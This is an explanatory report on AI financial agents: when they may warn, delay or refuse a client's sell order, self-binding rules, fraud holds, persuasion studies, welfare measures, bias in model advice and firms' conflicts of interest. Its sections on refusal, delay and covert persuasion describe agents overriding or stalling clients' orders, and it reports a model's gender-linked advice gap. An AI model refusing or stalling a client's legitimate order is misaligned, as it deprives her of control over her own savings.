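An explicit order from the client carries the most authority, because the money is hers, she can explain what she wants, and she will live with the result. The agent may argue against the order, but if she understands the risk and still wants to go ahead, the agent needs a very strong reason to stop her.

A client's predicted wish carries much less weight than a choice she has made. If the agent sells because its model predicts she would, she hasn't made a choice to respect, and the firm must defend the trade as its own. Some researchers get better results by training a system to imitate people's behaviour directly, but Benthall and Shekman advise against this for a fiduciary, which has to serve the client's best interests. They add that a person may want a fiduciary precisely because she can't act in her own best interests.

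Predictions that a particular client will panic are also usually wrong. Elkind and colleagues trained a neural network to predict panic sales a month ahead. It correctly identified 69.5% of the investors who went on to sell in panic and 81.5% of those who didn't. On average, though, only 0.1% of investors are panic selling at any time, according to ThinkAdvisor. Among 100,000 clients, such a model would catch about 70 of the 100 panic sellers and wrongly flag about 18,500 others, so only one in 267 flagged clients would be about to panic sell. If panic were ten times as common during a crash, the figure would be one in 27. Warning every flagged client would do little damage, but freezing their accounts or selling their shares would wrong nearly everyone affected.

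A standing rule, such as "sell if my fund drops below $80 a share", is a harder case because the client did decide it, but before she knew the circumstances. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of an agent that sets out to buy groceries, including eggs, just after an outbreak of bird flu. It must weigh the higher price against going without a staple food, which its instructions may not have covered. Similarly, if the client's fund splits each share into two, the price halves while the value of her holding stays the same. If the new price is below $80, an agent that follows her words exactly will sell everything. The agent should follow a standing rule in the circumstances she had in mind when she made it, and check with her in others.

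### Assuming more patience than the client shows

Benthall and Shekman's idea of advising the client as if she were more patient is a middle course between copying her and replacing her goals. It uses a standard formula from reinforcement learning, in which the value of a choice depends on its immediate reward and what follows from it:

value = reward now + d × expected value later

Here d is a number between 0 and 1 that measures patience. The agent learns what the client finds rewarding by assuming one value of d, then advises her using the same rewards but a higher d. She still decides what is worth having, but the agent gives the future more weight than she seems to.

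The best case for this adjustment involves present bias, the habit of discounting everything that isn't immediate. Suppose a client values any later payment at 70% of its amount. To her, $110 next month is worth $77 now, so she takes $100 today. Without the bias, she would wait for the $110.

Her own choices provide evidence against the bias. When she chooses between $100 in twelve months and $110 in thirteen, both are in the future, so she values them at $70 and $77 and prefers to wait. If she chooses again once the twelve months are up, she will take the $100. An agent that removes the bias brings her decision into line with the one she already makes in advance.

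Raising d in general is harder to defend, because it would impose the builder's patience on a client who isn't contradicting herself. Benthall and Shekman's version allows either correction, because it requires only more patience.

The agent also has to be sure that the client is acting out of impatience. Someone who takes $100 today over $110 later may need the money for rent or doubt that the $110 will arrive. Benthall and Shekman warn that a discount rate calculated from a person's behaviour may reflect the method of calculation more than anything she values.

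Present bias could play a part in a panic sale, because the relief comes at once and the cost comes later. With a bias of 0.7, our client would treat the expected gain of $17,600 from holding as if it were $12,320. If ending the worry today were worth $15,000 to her, the bias would lead her to sell when she would otherwise hold. Correcting for the bias changes her choice only if the relief is worth between $12,320 and $17,600, which is a fairly narrow range. Part of the relief would also come later, as months of better sleep, and the bias would make her undervalue that too.

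Benthall and Shekman present the adjustment as a basis for recommendations, and it should probably be used only for that. The client can reject advice to be more patient, but she may not notice if an agent trades for her as if she were more patient.

### From compliance to refusal

When the client orders the sale herself, the agent can respond in at least six ways, which the table lists roughly from least to most intrusive.

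| Response | The case for it | Sign of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Comply: sell at once | She may know something the agent doesn't | The agent obeys just as quickly when she has typed $160,000 instead of $16,000 |
| Warn: state the likely cost, then sell if she confirms | It takes seconds and leaves the decision with her | The same warning precedes every trade, so she stops reading it |
| Ask: find out why she is selling | Her reason may change which choice is best | The questions continue until she gives up |
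| Delay: wait for a fixed time | Fear may pass, and a fraud may come to light | The delay has no end date, or she never agreed to it |
| Do part: sell some now and discuss the rest | It limits her losses in both directions | The agent tells her it has carried out the whole order |
| Refuse: leave the shares alone | It can prevent a loss that nobody could reverse | The agent's only reason is that it would take more risk than she would |

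British regulators have an approach to warning and then complying when a client wants to act against advice. They call such a person an insistent client. *Pension reforms and insistent clients*, from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British advisers, requires the adviser to first give clear advice that suits the client. Reichman's *FCA unveils three step process to deal with insistent clients* quotes the regulator's view that no rule prevents the adviser from then doing what the client insists on. The FCA's *COBS 9.5A Additional guidance for firms with insistent clients* (2018) explains how a firm can do this and still act in the client's best interests, as the rules require. According to the trade publication International Adviser, firms should make the full risks clear and consider keeping a record of all communications. An AI agent can easily keep such a record, though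 it may protect the firm more than the client.

A good warning is specific to the client. If the agent says "Investments can go down as well as up", it doesn't help her decide, because that is true of every order. A more useful warning would be "If you sell now and shares regain their old price, you will have $40,000 less at 67", provided the agent also mentions what she would lose by holding if shares kept falling.

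Asking the client a question is often better than warning her, and the earlier test of clarifying questions suggests that a single good one can be enough. Benthall and Shekman connect such questions to a fiduciary's duty to disclose relevant facts. They suggest that a system that detects that its model of the client's goals doesn't cover the present decision might have to tell her and ask for more information. If she says she has lost her job, the agent should help her sell.

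If a client clearly orders the agent to sell $160,000 of shares and it waits a day while they drop another 3%, she loses $4,800. A firm that imposes the delay without her agreement should expect to compensate her for that loss, but if she chose the waiting period herself, she accepted the risk.

Selling half would cut the expected cost from $17,600, if she sells everything, to $8,800. It would also cut the loss from a further 10% fall from $16,000, if she sells nothing, to $8,000. It makes most sense for the agent to offer this option, because she would be changing her own order by accepting, whereas an agent that sold half without asking would be disobeying half of it.

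An agent's refusal can restrict a client more than a human adviser's. A client whose adviser refuses an order can call another broker, but if an agent controls the only convenient route to her account, its refusal to sell effectively locks up her savings. An agent that declines an order should therefore tell her immediately and show her how to place it without the agent's help. The main exception is suspected fraud, where an easy way around the agent would help the thief.

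### Rules the client sets to bind herself

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths, so he orders his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begs for release. A client can set milder limits in advance on what her agent will let her do. When markets are calm, she might write: "After a fall of 15% or more, sell no more than a tenth of my shares each week, unless I need the cash."

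If she panicked when her fund reached $160,000, this rule would let her sell $16,000 in the first week, and she would need ten weeks to sell everything. During that time prices might recover or her fear might pass. If neither happened, she would still be out of the fund after the tenth week. The agent would not have overruled her, because she gave the order and set the limit herself.

The client made the rule while calm and will want to break it in another state of mind, but she isn't always better informed when calm. Her rule deserves more weight if she wrote it soon after living through a market fall, with a record of her own past sales in front of her, than if she ticked a box when opening the account.

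The client also needs a way to cancel the rule, or she may be unable to pay for an operation. A notice period of, say, three days is a reasonable compromise, because a rule she could cancel instantly would do nothing. The rule should expire after a year unless she renews it, because a limit that suits her at 60 could be dangerous at 67, when she starts living on the money. Even with the rule in place, she can dismiss the agent and make the sale herself, so the rule works only as long as she wants the agent's help.

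A firm could abuse this idea by putting such a limit in its standard terms and calling it the client's choice. The agent should be able to show when she set the limit, what it told her about the risks, and which exceptions she asked for.

### Holds when someone else may be behind the order

The argument for intervening changes when a stranger is influencing the client. If a caller who claims to be from her bank persuades our client to sell her fund and wire him the money, the order is hers, but following it serves the caller. Cohen (2026), in *Edward Jones backs senior protection rules after $3 million account freeze*, cites FBI figures of more than $7.7 billion in reported losses among victims over 60.

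The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokers under the SEC's supervision, lets them pause some of these orders. FINRA's *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults* allows a broker to hold a payment or a securities trade if the broker reasonably believes that someone has exploited, is exploiting or will try to exploit the client. The rule covers clients aged 65 or over, and younger adults who the broker reasonably believes cannot protect their own interests because of an impairment.

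The broker must start an internal review immediately. Within two business days it must tell everyone authorised to trade on the account, and any trusted contact the client has named, unless it can't reach them or suspects them of the exploitation. The hold lasts up to 15 business days. The broker can add 10 more if its review supports the suspicion, and another 30 if it has also reported the matter to a state regulator, agency or court, for a maximum of 55 business days, or about eleven weeks.

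An ordinary panic sale doesn't qualify for a hold under FINRA's rule. FINRA defines exploitation as the wrongful taking of a client's property, or gaining control of it by means such as deception, intimidation or undue influence. A client who makes a poor decision by herself has not been exploited. Our client is also too young for the rule, since she is 60 and has no impairment. And an agent could not impose a hold alone, because the rule reserves that decision for people in the firm's supervisory, compliance or legal staff. The agent's role is to alert them when an order looks strange.

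The Edward Jones case that Cohen describes shows how a hold can alienate a client. An 86-year-old man in Dallas with a $3 million account wanted money to help relatives, pay $10,000 in tax, cover his bills and build up an emergency fund. The firm asked for seven documents to prove his identity. He produced six, and the firm locked him out of his account under Rule 2165. He said staff had alluded to his age and suggested he probably had dementia. After two decades with the firm, he began moving his money to Merrill Lynch.

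Edward Jones declined an interview about the case but said in a statement that it follows safeguards the industry requires. Its director of senior client protection told Cohen that age is a factor but never the only one, and listed other warning signs, such as a sudden change in withdrawals or a new person who takes over the conversation. We can't tell from press reports whether the firm had good grounds, but it could probably have restricted the client less. The rule allows holds without requiring them, and a hold can apply to a particular payment, so a firm in this position could send the tax straight to the government while it looked into the rest.

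FINRA has proposed extending these powers. A new Rule 2166 would let brokers delay a suspicious payment or trade for up to 10 business days whatever the client's age, so it would cover our client (FINRA, 2026). Amendments to Rule 2165 would raise the maximum hold from 55 business days to 145, or about seven months, in limited cases where the authorities need more time. FINRA filed the proposals with the SEC on August 13, and the comment period ran until September 30.

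*American Securities Association urges tweaks to FINRA elder‑fraud proposal* (InvestmentNews, 2026) reports that the industry group supported short delays in its response to an earlier consultation in March, but warned that long holds could lock older people out of their accounts. This distinction seems right. Ten days gives the client time to call her real bank and discover the fraud, but seven months without her savings could harm her as much as the theft would.

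### Changing her mind by conversation

The agent may not need to override the client if it can show her that she is mistaken. Ross, So and Lo (2026), in *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, tested this kind of persuasion in three experiments with American workers. Participants rated ten common misconceptions about money from −100 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). One was that trading is free if the broker charges no commission. Participants then explained why they found the statement they had rated highest convincing, and a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o tried to talk them out of it using arguments supplied by finance professors.

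In the first experiment, belief in the misconception fell by about 30 points more than belief in a neutral statement, such as "cats are better pets than dogs". After allowing for how strongly people held each view at the start, the difference was about 18 points. The correction was still detectable ten days later among the 114 people who returned. On average, people ended up close to neutral and didn't adopt the opposite view.

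The second experiment compared four activities. People whose chatbot had instructions to persuade them moved 49 points further from the misconception than people who did an unrelated task. A chatbot with instructions to discuss the belief neutrally produced no average correction, and it often made matters worse. Ross and colleagues counted people as entrenched if they became at least 5 points more convinced:

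| Activity | Share who became entrenched |
|---|---|
| Unrelated task | 10.8% |
| Writing down their own reasons | 19.6% |
| Neutral discussion with a chatbot | 27.6% |
| Conversation with a chatbot trying to persuade them | 8.3% |

The first and last figures are statistically indistinguishable. The neutral chatbot may have done poorly because discussing a belief without challenging it makes the belief seem reasonable. GPT-4o was also unreliable on the facts. When Ross and colleagues asked it about the same statements five times, it sometimes agreed with a misconception and sometimes disagreed.

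The comparison probably overstates how well persuasion works. Only the persuading chatbot held a conversation of several turns, and the researchers excluded people from that group who had sent fewer than three relevant messages. They kept 76% of that group and at least 95% of each other group. The people who wouldn't engage may have been the hardest to persuade.

In the third experiment, the persuading chatbot adjusted its language to how much each person said they knew about investing. Arguments pitched well below a person's level corrected the misconception by 29 points less than matched ones, and people found them less convincing. Arguments pitched well above their level worked about as well as matched ones. Our client, who has invested through two market falls, may stop listening to an agent that explains what a share is.

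All these results concern beliefs that people reported, and nobody observed a trade. The misconception closest to a panic sale, that most people can pick the market's peaks and troughs, was the strongest belief of only 17 participants across the three studies. Participants were also sitting calmly at a computer. A client who has just lost $40,000 may be less willing to debate, even though she has the most reason to do so then.

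### When persuasion respects her autonomy

The experiments suggest that strict neutrality is a poor way to respect a client. If she believes that a broad fund that has fallen 20% is bound to reach zero, a neutral chat about why she feels that way may leave her more certain. The agent should tell her plainly that she is wrong about the fund. But her wish to sleep at night isn't a misconception, and an agent told only to stop her from selling would argue against that wish as well as her false belief.

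*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people lose control over their own judgments when they use AI, offers a test of whether the AI reflects values the user has already expressed or introduces one she hasn't endorsed. "You told me that retiring at 67 matters most, and selling makes that less likely" passes, provided the client did say it. "Serious investors don't sell in a panic" fails, because it brings in an ideal of seriousness that she may not share. The study also treats repeated requests for instructions as a warning sign. If the client keeps asking "what should I do?" and accepts each answer, she is handing over the decision, even if the agent phrases everything as a suggestion.

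Openness is another condition. In the third experiment, Ross and colleagues told the chatbot to match its language to the person's knowledge without revealing that it was doing so. That is harmless enough in a study of true statements about fees, and a good teacher does much the same, but a firm could use the same instructions with different arguments to sell its own funds. If the agent is trying to change the client's mind, it should say so at the start and tell her its recommendation, so that she can discount it if she likes.

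An agent could also let the client choose before it gives advice. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) and *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) both use this order in experiments on financial decisions. People make a choice, see the AI's advice and may then revise their choice. In practice, this order would give the client a record of how much the agent's advice changed her decision. Ross and colleagues found that people who wrote out their reasons for a mistaken belief tended to cling to it, which suggests asking only for her initial decision, without her reasons.

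### The objection that the agent would be overbearing

Many clients would dislike an agent that questioned their orders, and some would reasonably say they had hired a tool, not a guardian. Erickson takes this worry seriously and wants agents to be advisers rather than moral authorities. Such an agent could still direct someone to a gambling site, for example, and suggest a helpline if they showed clear signs of a gambling problem. Erickson admits that it remains difficult to decide which harms an agent should prevent.

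Part of the answer is to intervene rarely. The firm could warn the client only when an order involves a large part of her savings, would be costly to reverse and conflicts with something she has said she wants. Moving $2,000 between two similar funds meets none of these conditions. Selling her whole share fund after a fall meets all of them, since she could buy back only at the market price at the time. She might see one such warning every few years.

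The client should also be able to choose how much the agent argues with her. If she asks it to be brief, a one-line warning may be enough. A firm that has agreed to give her continuing advice can't offer to stop advising her altogether, because she cannot waive its underlying duty. But it can stop repeating its warning once she has heard the reasons and decided.

Intervention could still fall unfairly on some clients. A model trained to spot unusual withdrawals by older people will also question more of their ordinary ones, and a competent 86-year-old may feel accused when politely asked for a seventh document. The agent should give its specific reason for concern, such as a new payee or a caller's instructions. If the client's age is the only reason a firm can give, the firm should let the payment go through.

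Erickson expects commercial pressure to push agents to agree too readily, because users who are told they are wrong may be less satisfied and use the product less. That is plausible for a chatbot, but a firm that earns a percentage of our client's savings has an incentive to have its agent object when she wants to move them elsewhere. She would have good reason to be suspicious if the agent questioned her withdrawals but never her deposits.

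## Checking whether clients end up better off

An agent can give every warning and observe every waiting period and still leave its client poorer or more anxious than she would have been without it. To find out, someone has to choose a measure of how well she is doing and estimate how she would have done without the agent.

### What each yardstick leaves out

Returns are easy to misread. If shares rise by 20% and an agent that holds only shares earns a client 18%, she is richer, but an index fund would have earned her more. Investors call the part of a return that comes from exposure to the market beta, and the rest alpha. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), a simple trend-following rule made more money than any of the six general-purpose agents tested. Some of the agents did beat a fund that tracks the S&P 500, but a single run over one year wasn't enough to tell most of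 the models apart, so a few good months are weak evidence that an agent has skill.

Returns also don't measure risk. The Sharpe ratio adjusts for risk by dividing a portfolio's average return above cash by the standard deviation of its returns, but it doesn't show whether the client could afford the losses in bad years.

Life-cycle theory, the standard economic account of saving, looks at spending instead. It assumes that a person plans her saving and investing to maximise the expected value of:

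u(c₀) + βu(c₁) + β²u(c₂) + …, where u(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

Here c₀, c₁ and so on are her spending in each year, β is her patience and γ her aversion to risk. Suppose γ is 5 and she has an even chance of retiring on $30,000 or $50,000 a year. The average is $40,000, but she values the gamble the same as a guaranteed $34,600. This measure depends on someone supplying β and γ, which is a weakness. The basic formula also has no term for months of dread or for money she wants to leave to her niece.

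Whether advice is suitable depends on what the adviser knew at the time, not on how lucky the client was in the market afterwards. But suitability is only a minimum standard, so suitable advice can still be needlessly expensive.

A client's later approval depends heavily on luck, even though relying on it seems to respect her most. A poor decision to sell looks wise if shares drop again. People also approve of results when they can't see the alternative. In Anthropic's staff market, employees whose agents ran on the weaker model got worse prices but rated their deals just as fair. A firm would learn more by showing the client the odds and the alternatives, and asking her to judge a decision before she knows how it turned out.

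### Simulating a lifetime of following the advice

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, applied the life-cycle yardstick to GPT-5.2. They asked 1,000 American adults to write three prompts, one describing their finances, one asking for advice on spending over the coming year, and one asking for advice on investing. After screening, they kept 952 people's prompts. Most were short; the descriptions averaged 43 words, and only about a third of them mentioned a dollar amount.

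They then simulated 1,000 people who start work at 22 with no savings and retire at 65. Each year, the program took a prompt written by someone of similar age, income and employment status, replaced the figures with the simulated person's own, and sent it to GPT-5.2, which had no access to its earlier advice. A smaller model converted the reply into amounts to spend and to put into bonds, diversified share funds, individual shares and other risky assets such as crypto. The program then drew random changes in pay, employment and market returns, and updated the person's savings.

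Following the advice would bring most people closer to what the theory broadly recommends. A third of the real respondents owned no shares, and more than a fifth of every age group had under $10,000 in financial wealth. In the simulation, nearly everyone came to own shares, mostly through diversified funds, and virtually everyone had over $10,000 by age 30. The recommended allocation to shares averaged about 65% and declined after age 45. Much of the improvement depended on following the advice for years, since following it once would raise the average allocation to shares by only about 5 percentage points.

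The advice fitted the theory less well in its details. Choukhmane and colleagues searched for the values of β and γ that would lead a perfectly rational planner to save and invest as GPT-5.2 recommended. The best-fitting γ was 5.3, which is ordinary, but the best β was 1.034. A value above 1 means caring more about the future than the present. At 1.034, the same satisfaction counts for about 26% more if it comes seven years later. One possible explanation is a wish to leave an inheritance, though few prompts mentioned this. Another is that GPT-5.2 recommended extra saving because people tend to save less than they are told to. Either way, the client receives a correction for impatience that she never requested and that is much larger than most people's behaviour would justify.

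The advice also did little to keep spending steady. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half and their recommended spending fell by a similar proportion, although they had savings for this situation. In retirement, over 98% of recommended withdrawals were 4% or less of the person's assets, while the rational planner almost never withdrew so little. Suppose our client retires with $400,000, earns 2% a year above inflation and withdraws 4% of the balance each year. She would withdraw $16,000 in the first year and still have about $247,000 in today's money at 90. That could be a sensible reserve for nursing care, or money she could have spent on holidays over the previous two decades.

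GPT-5.2's advice usually concerned where to put new savings, and it seldom told people to rebalance what they already had after the market moved. If our client's share fund fell by 30%, shares would make up 41% of her savings instead of half, and she would have to buy $30,000 of shares to restore the balance. Not rebalancing would suit a client who hates buying in a falling market, but her exposure to risk would then depend on recent prices instead of a plan.

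Better prompts solved some of these problems. When Choukhmane and colleagues supplied full financial details and told the model to act as a professional adviser trained in life-cycle planning, β fell to 0.990 and spending became steadier, but the failure to rebalance remained. With the ordinary prompts, Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave advice broadly similar to GPT-5.2's.

The simulation measures what would happen if people followed the advice every year for a lifetime. Real clients ignore some advice and stop following some of the rest, perhaps during a crash, when following it matters most.

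### Why women and men received different advice

When Choukhmane and colleagues ran the simulation with only prompts written by women, average wealth at 60 was 4.1% lower than with prompts written by men, mainly because the model recommended fewer shares. Prompts from people who had never used AI for financial advice led to 5.7% less wealth, mostly because the model advised them to save less.

The gender gap could arise because women and men ask for different things, or because the model treats them differently when they ask for the same thing. To separate the two, the researchers took the 83% of prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. A prompt by a woman was therefore as likely to carry a man's label as a woman's. They then estimated:

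change in recommended share allocation = a × (a woman wrote the prompt) + b × (the label says "woman") + an average for people of similar age, income and employment + noise

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it isn't. The estimates were −0.96 percentage points for a and −0.54 for b, which give these differences from a prompt that a man wrote and that carried a man's label:

| Who wrote the prompt | Label "I am a man" | Label "I am a woman" |
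|---|---|---|
| A man | 0 | −0.54 points |
| A woman | −0.96 points | −1.50 points |

About two thirds of the 1.50-point gap therefore comes from what people write and one third from the model's response to the label. This split is for diversified share funds and a single year's advice, so it cannot be applied to the 4.1% gap in lifetime wealth.

The part of the difference in allocations that comes from the prompts isn't necessarily fair. Men wrote more about stocks and investment strategies, and women wrote more about debt and safe deposits. An allocation with fewer shares respects a woman's wishes if she asks about deposits because she wants safety, but it perpetuates an existing disadvantage if she asks because nobody ever explained share funds to her.

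The part that comes from the gender label is harder to defend. The model may be using gender as a clue to risk preferences or job security, or it may be repeating a stereotype from its training data. An agent that can read our client's accounts and ask her questions has little need for that clue. A difference of 0.54 percentage points would put $2,160 less of her money in shares, which is a small sum, but the firm would still struggle to explain it to her.

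Racial labels had no detectable effect on the recommended allocations. Choukhmane and colleagues caution that "I am Black" is the kind of statement that developers' safeguards are likely to catch, so names or dialect might still influence the advice.

### Matching what she says but not what she can afford

Suitability requires an adviser to consider the client's whole situation, and *One Size Fits None* tested whether models do. Ross and Lo invented 1,000 clients whose ages, incomes, savings and debts varied almost independently, which made it possible to separate the effects of these facts. Four OpenAI models each built a portfolio for every client from a menu of 20 products. Ross and Lo then fitted simpler statistical models that predicted the portfolios from the clients' facts, and calculated how much each fact contributed to the predictions. If s₁, s₂ and so on are those contributions,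 scaled to add up to 1, the concentration index is:

FC = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_k²

The index equals 1 if a single fact determines the allocation and 1/k if all k facts matter equally. It was 0.78 for GPT-4o's allocations to shares, because stated risk tolerance had 88% of the weight.

Ross and Lo report that risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the weight in most models, while GPT-5.4 drew on more facts. GPT-5.4's advantage was modest in share allocations, where risk tolerance had 55% of the weight, compared with 54% for the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and 69% for GPT-5.4 Nano. It did better with cash, where the client's liquid assets mattered most. Requiring GPT-5.4 to search the web reduced the weight on risk tolerance only to 51% and made different clients' portfolios more alike.

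Nobody knows the right weight, and Ross and Lo claim only that a sound allocation shouldn't depend almost entirely on one fact. The weights also depend on which clients the researchers invent. If all the clients had been 60, age would have had no weight. The index is therefore more useful for comparing models than for deciding whether one is good enough.

Even so, relying heavily on the risk answer is a serious defect. The answer is noisy, and clients who give the same answer can differ greatly in risk capacity. Suppose our client and her neighbour are the same age, have $400,000 each and both say they will take substantial risk, but the neighbour has a smaller pension. The table assumes that their savings keep pace with inflation, that neither adds to them, and that shares might lose half their value.

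| | Our client | Her neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending her savings must cover | $12,000 | $16,000 |
| Total needed from 67 to 90 | $276,000 | $368,000 |
| Loss she can afford | $124,000 | $32,000 |
| Most she can safely hold in shares | $248,000 (62%) | $64,000 (16%) |

An agent that looked only at their answers about risk might put 80% of both women's savings into shares, and could truthfully tell each that the portfolio matched her stated preference. If shares then halved and didn't recover, each would have $240,000 left. Our client's money would run out three years before she turned 90, and her neighbour's eight years before.

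Reading the agent's explanations won't reliably reveal this problem, because an explanation can mention a pension that had no effect on the portfolio. A better check is to change one fact and run the request again. If the neighbour's portfolio stays the same when her pension is cut in half, the agent isn't basing it on her capacity for loss.

### The human advisers an agent might replace

These faults matter less if a client's alternative is an adviser who has them too. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero studied a large sample of Canadian advisers and their clients in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (2021). The advisers traded often, chased past returns, diversified too little and preferred expensive, actively managed funds. They invested their own money in the same way and earned net returns of −3% a year, similar to their clients'. They continued to do so after they left the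 industry, so they weren't investing this way just to win over clients.

Some advisers are paid in ways that tempt them to mislead clients, but these advisers seem to have believed what they said. Disclosing a conflict of interest would not have helped their clients, because the problem was competence, which falls under the duty of care. A model that learned about investing from such advisers' writing could pick up the same beliefs, although GPT-5.2's preference for diversified funds suggests it has avoided some of them.

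Human advice is often less personal than it seems. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (Feng, Li and Liu, 2025) cites another Canadian study, in which advisers' own characteristics explained more of the variation in clients' portfolios than the clients' risk tolerance, age or investment horizon did. The advised portfolios cost about 2.5% a year, roughly 1.5 percentage points more than comparable funds that adjust their mix of assets as the investor ages. On a $400,000 portfolio, the difference is about $6,000 a year.

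King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) describes a study in which 190 professional advisers and nine language models chose from seven portfolios for the same ten fictional wealthy clients. The advisers tended to project their own preferences onto clients. Most of the AI configurations were more cautious than the advisers and responded less to differences between clients, but some newer models recommended more risk than the advisers did.

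Under the average human recommendation, £100,000 would grow to an estimated £230,700 in 20 years, compared with £189,100 under the most cautious AI configuration. A typical adviser's fee of 1% a year would reduce the human figure to about £190,300, removing nearly all the difference. But the researchers applied no fee to the AI advice, and a firm that puts a model inside a paid service would probably charge one. They also judged the portfolios largely by final wealth, a measure that favours shares and doesn't account for whether a client needed the money sooner.

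### What happened to people who used robo-advisers

The comparisons between models and advisers rest on invented clients. The best evidence about real ones comes from the older robo-advisers.

D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2018), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising*, studied an Indian broker's tool that calculated a better mix of shares and let clients make all the trades with one click. Clients who had held fewer than five stocks became more diversified, took less risk and earned better returns. Those who had held more than ten traded more and so paid more in fees, but the tool had no effect on their average performance. Both groups became less prone to some common biases, such as selling winners too early and keeping losers too long.

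People who choose a new tool may differ from those who don't, so D’Acunto and colleagues used the broker's records of phone calls its staff had made to promote the tool. They compared clients who answered and used the tool during the call with clients who missed a call on the same day, and the results held up. The comparison is still imperfect, because everyone in the first group had agreed to try the tool, while some in the second might have refused.

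In *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising*, Rossi and Utkus (2024) followed over 55,000 Vanguard clients who had managed their own investments before joining its robo-advice service between 2015 and 2017. The clients' median portfolio was $407,652, very close to our client's savings. The service traded for them automatically and gave them access to human advisers.

| Average portfolio | Before | After |
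|---|---|---|
| In index funds | 46% | 81% |
| In international funds | 11% | 31% |
| In shares | 56% | 59% |
| In cash | 19% | 2% |
| Yearly fund fees | 0.23% | 0.10% |

Whether this change left clients better off depends on the measure. Expected returns fell slightly, but volatility fell by 15.8%, so the Sharpe ratio rose by 16.1%. Fund fees more than halved, but the service charged up to 0.30% for its advice. On $400,000, a client who had paid $920 a year would now pay $400 in fund fees and $1,200 for the service. She would also save about six hours a year, which Rossi and Utkus value at $450.

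Rossi and Utkus call their results descriptive because clients chose when to join. They also point out that their measure leaves out earnings from work, wealth held elsewhere and peace of mind. Peace of mind may matter most to someone who has sold in two market falls.

Reher and Sokolinski (2024), in *Robo Advisors and Access to Wealth Management*, came closer to an experiment by studying what happened after a large US robo-adviser lowered its minimum balance. Middle-class investors who couldn't have joined before signed up, but poorer ones mostly didn't. Reher and Sokolinski estimate that the newcomers' welfare rose moderately, and about three times as much for middle-aged investors as for millennials. They observed the sign-ups directly but calculated the welfare gain with an economic model, so the gain depends on assumptions about what investors value.

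### Agents trading with real money

There is much less evidence on agents based on language models. In a paid online experiment at the University of Bayreuth (2026), AI advice helped people choose investments when it was correct and misled them when it was biased, so people at least act on it. Choukhmane and colleagues also mention early work by Moss, Wegner and Zechman, who used data from a real AI-powered investment adviser. Investors there followed its recommendations, and those who intervened more had worse risk-adjusted results, though this may be because they were worse investors to begin with rather than because they intervened.

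*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest record of accounts run by agents. The researchers' company let users put real cryptocurrency into 3,505 accounts, each run by an agent based on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. For 21 days in February and March 2026, the agents traded 12 memecoins, which are tokens whose value depends mostly on online enthusiasm. Of the accounts, 16.2% made a profit, and the median return was 0.492, which apparently means that the typical account lost about half its money.

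Users as a whole withdrew 92% of what they had deposited, so either larger accounts did far better or the two figures measure different things. Each trade also cost 2.3% in fees, so buying and then selling with the whole balance about 15 times would halve an account even if prices never moved.

The company's second group of agents traded with borrowed money from June to August, mostly in practice accounts that used live prices. In one week, 15% of these accounts were in profit, compared with 53% of a sample of ordinary traders on the same exchange. That sample came from the exchange's leaderboard, which may include too many successful traders. But the practice accounts had an advantage too, because they excluded some of the costs of real trading.

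The agents' handling of risk matters more to our client than their losses. They typically borrowed as much in volatile markets as in calm ones, so they took the most risk when prices were most erratic. Some calculated how far the price could move before the exchange would close their position, but they didn't trade any more cautiously. The exchange forcibly closed 5.8% of the positions where the agent had done this calculation, compared with 1.2% where it had not. Barton and colleagues improved the average result with a fixed rule that sold automatically after a 2% loss or a 4% gain, but not enough to make the agents profitable.

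Investing in memecoins or with borrowed money is very different from managing a retirement fund, and neither test shows how the same users would have done without an agent. Barton and colleagues' report of heavy losses is more believable because they work for the company that built the agents, but it is weak evidence about an agent that holds index funds for seven years. A firm could learn more by offering such an agent to a randomly chosen half of the clients on its waiting list, then comparing the two halves' savings, spending and worries over several years that include a market fall.

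## Finding and removing conflicts of interest

A trial of that kind would show whether clients do better with the agent than without it, but not whether they would do even better with an agent whose owner had nothing to sell. A firm has a conflict of interest when it earns more from one choice than from another that would serve the client at least as well. The conflict can affect the client even if nobody at the firm intends to harm her.

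### Where the firm's gain enters the agent

A firm's interests can influence the agent's choices at several points. The firm decides which products the agent can choose from and writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that a client normally never sees. It may also train the model further on its own records. Other software often ranks the options before the agent receives them, and the firm's interests can affect that ranking too.

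| Source of gain | Where it usually acts | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Commissions | Ranking or system prompt | The agent passes over a cheaper fund with the same holdings |
| In-house funds | Product menu | Every portfolio consists of the firm's own funds |
| Idle cash | Fixed portfolio rules | A large cash balance earns less than the market rate |
| Payment for order flow | Order routing, limits on trading | Frequent trades at slightly worse prices |
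| Advertising | System prompt, or the tools the agent uses | Sponsored products appear unasked and without a label |
| Engagement targets | Training | Alerts on bad days, praise for trading |
| Client data | Memory and logs | Offers arrive just after a bonus or an inheritance |

A conflict of interest created by in-house funds is hard to detect from the agent's answers alone. If the agent can choose only from those funds, it can choose honestly and explain its choice well, and the client still overpays. Someone has to compare the funds with those sold elsewhere. A conflict created by a sentence in the system prompt that names a sponsor is easier to find, at least for the firm, which can delete the sentence and see whether the recommendations change.

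The SEC's proposed rule *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023) adds a conflict that looks harmless. A firm that charges a percentage of the assets it manages has a reason to persuade a client to move money out of her employer's retirement plan, and to talk her out of using her savings to repay her mortgage. If she put $100,000 of those savings toward the mortgage, a firm charging 0.3% would lose $300 a year in fees.

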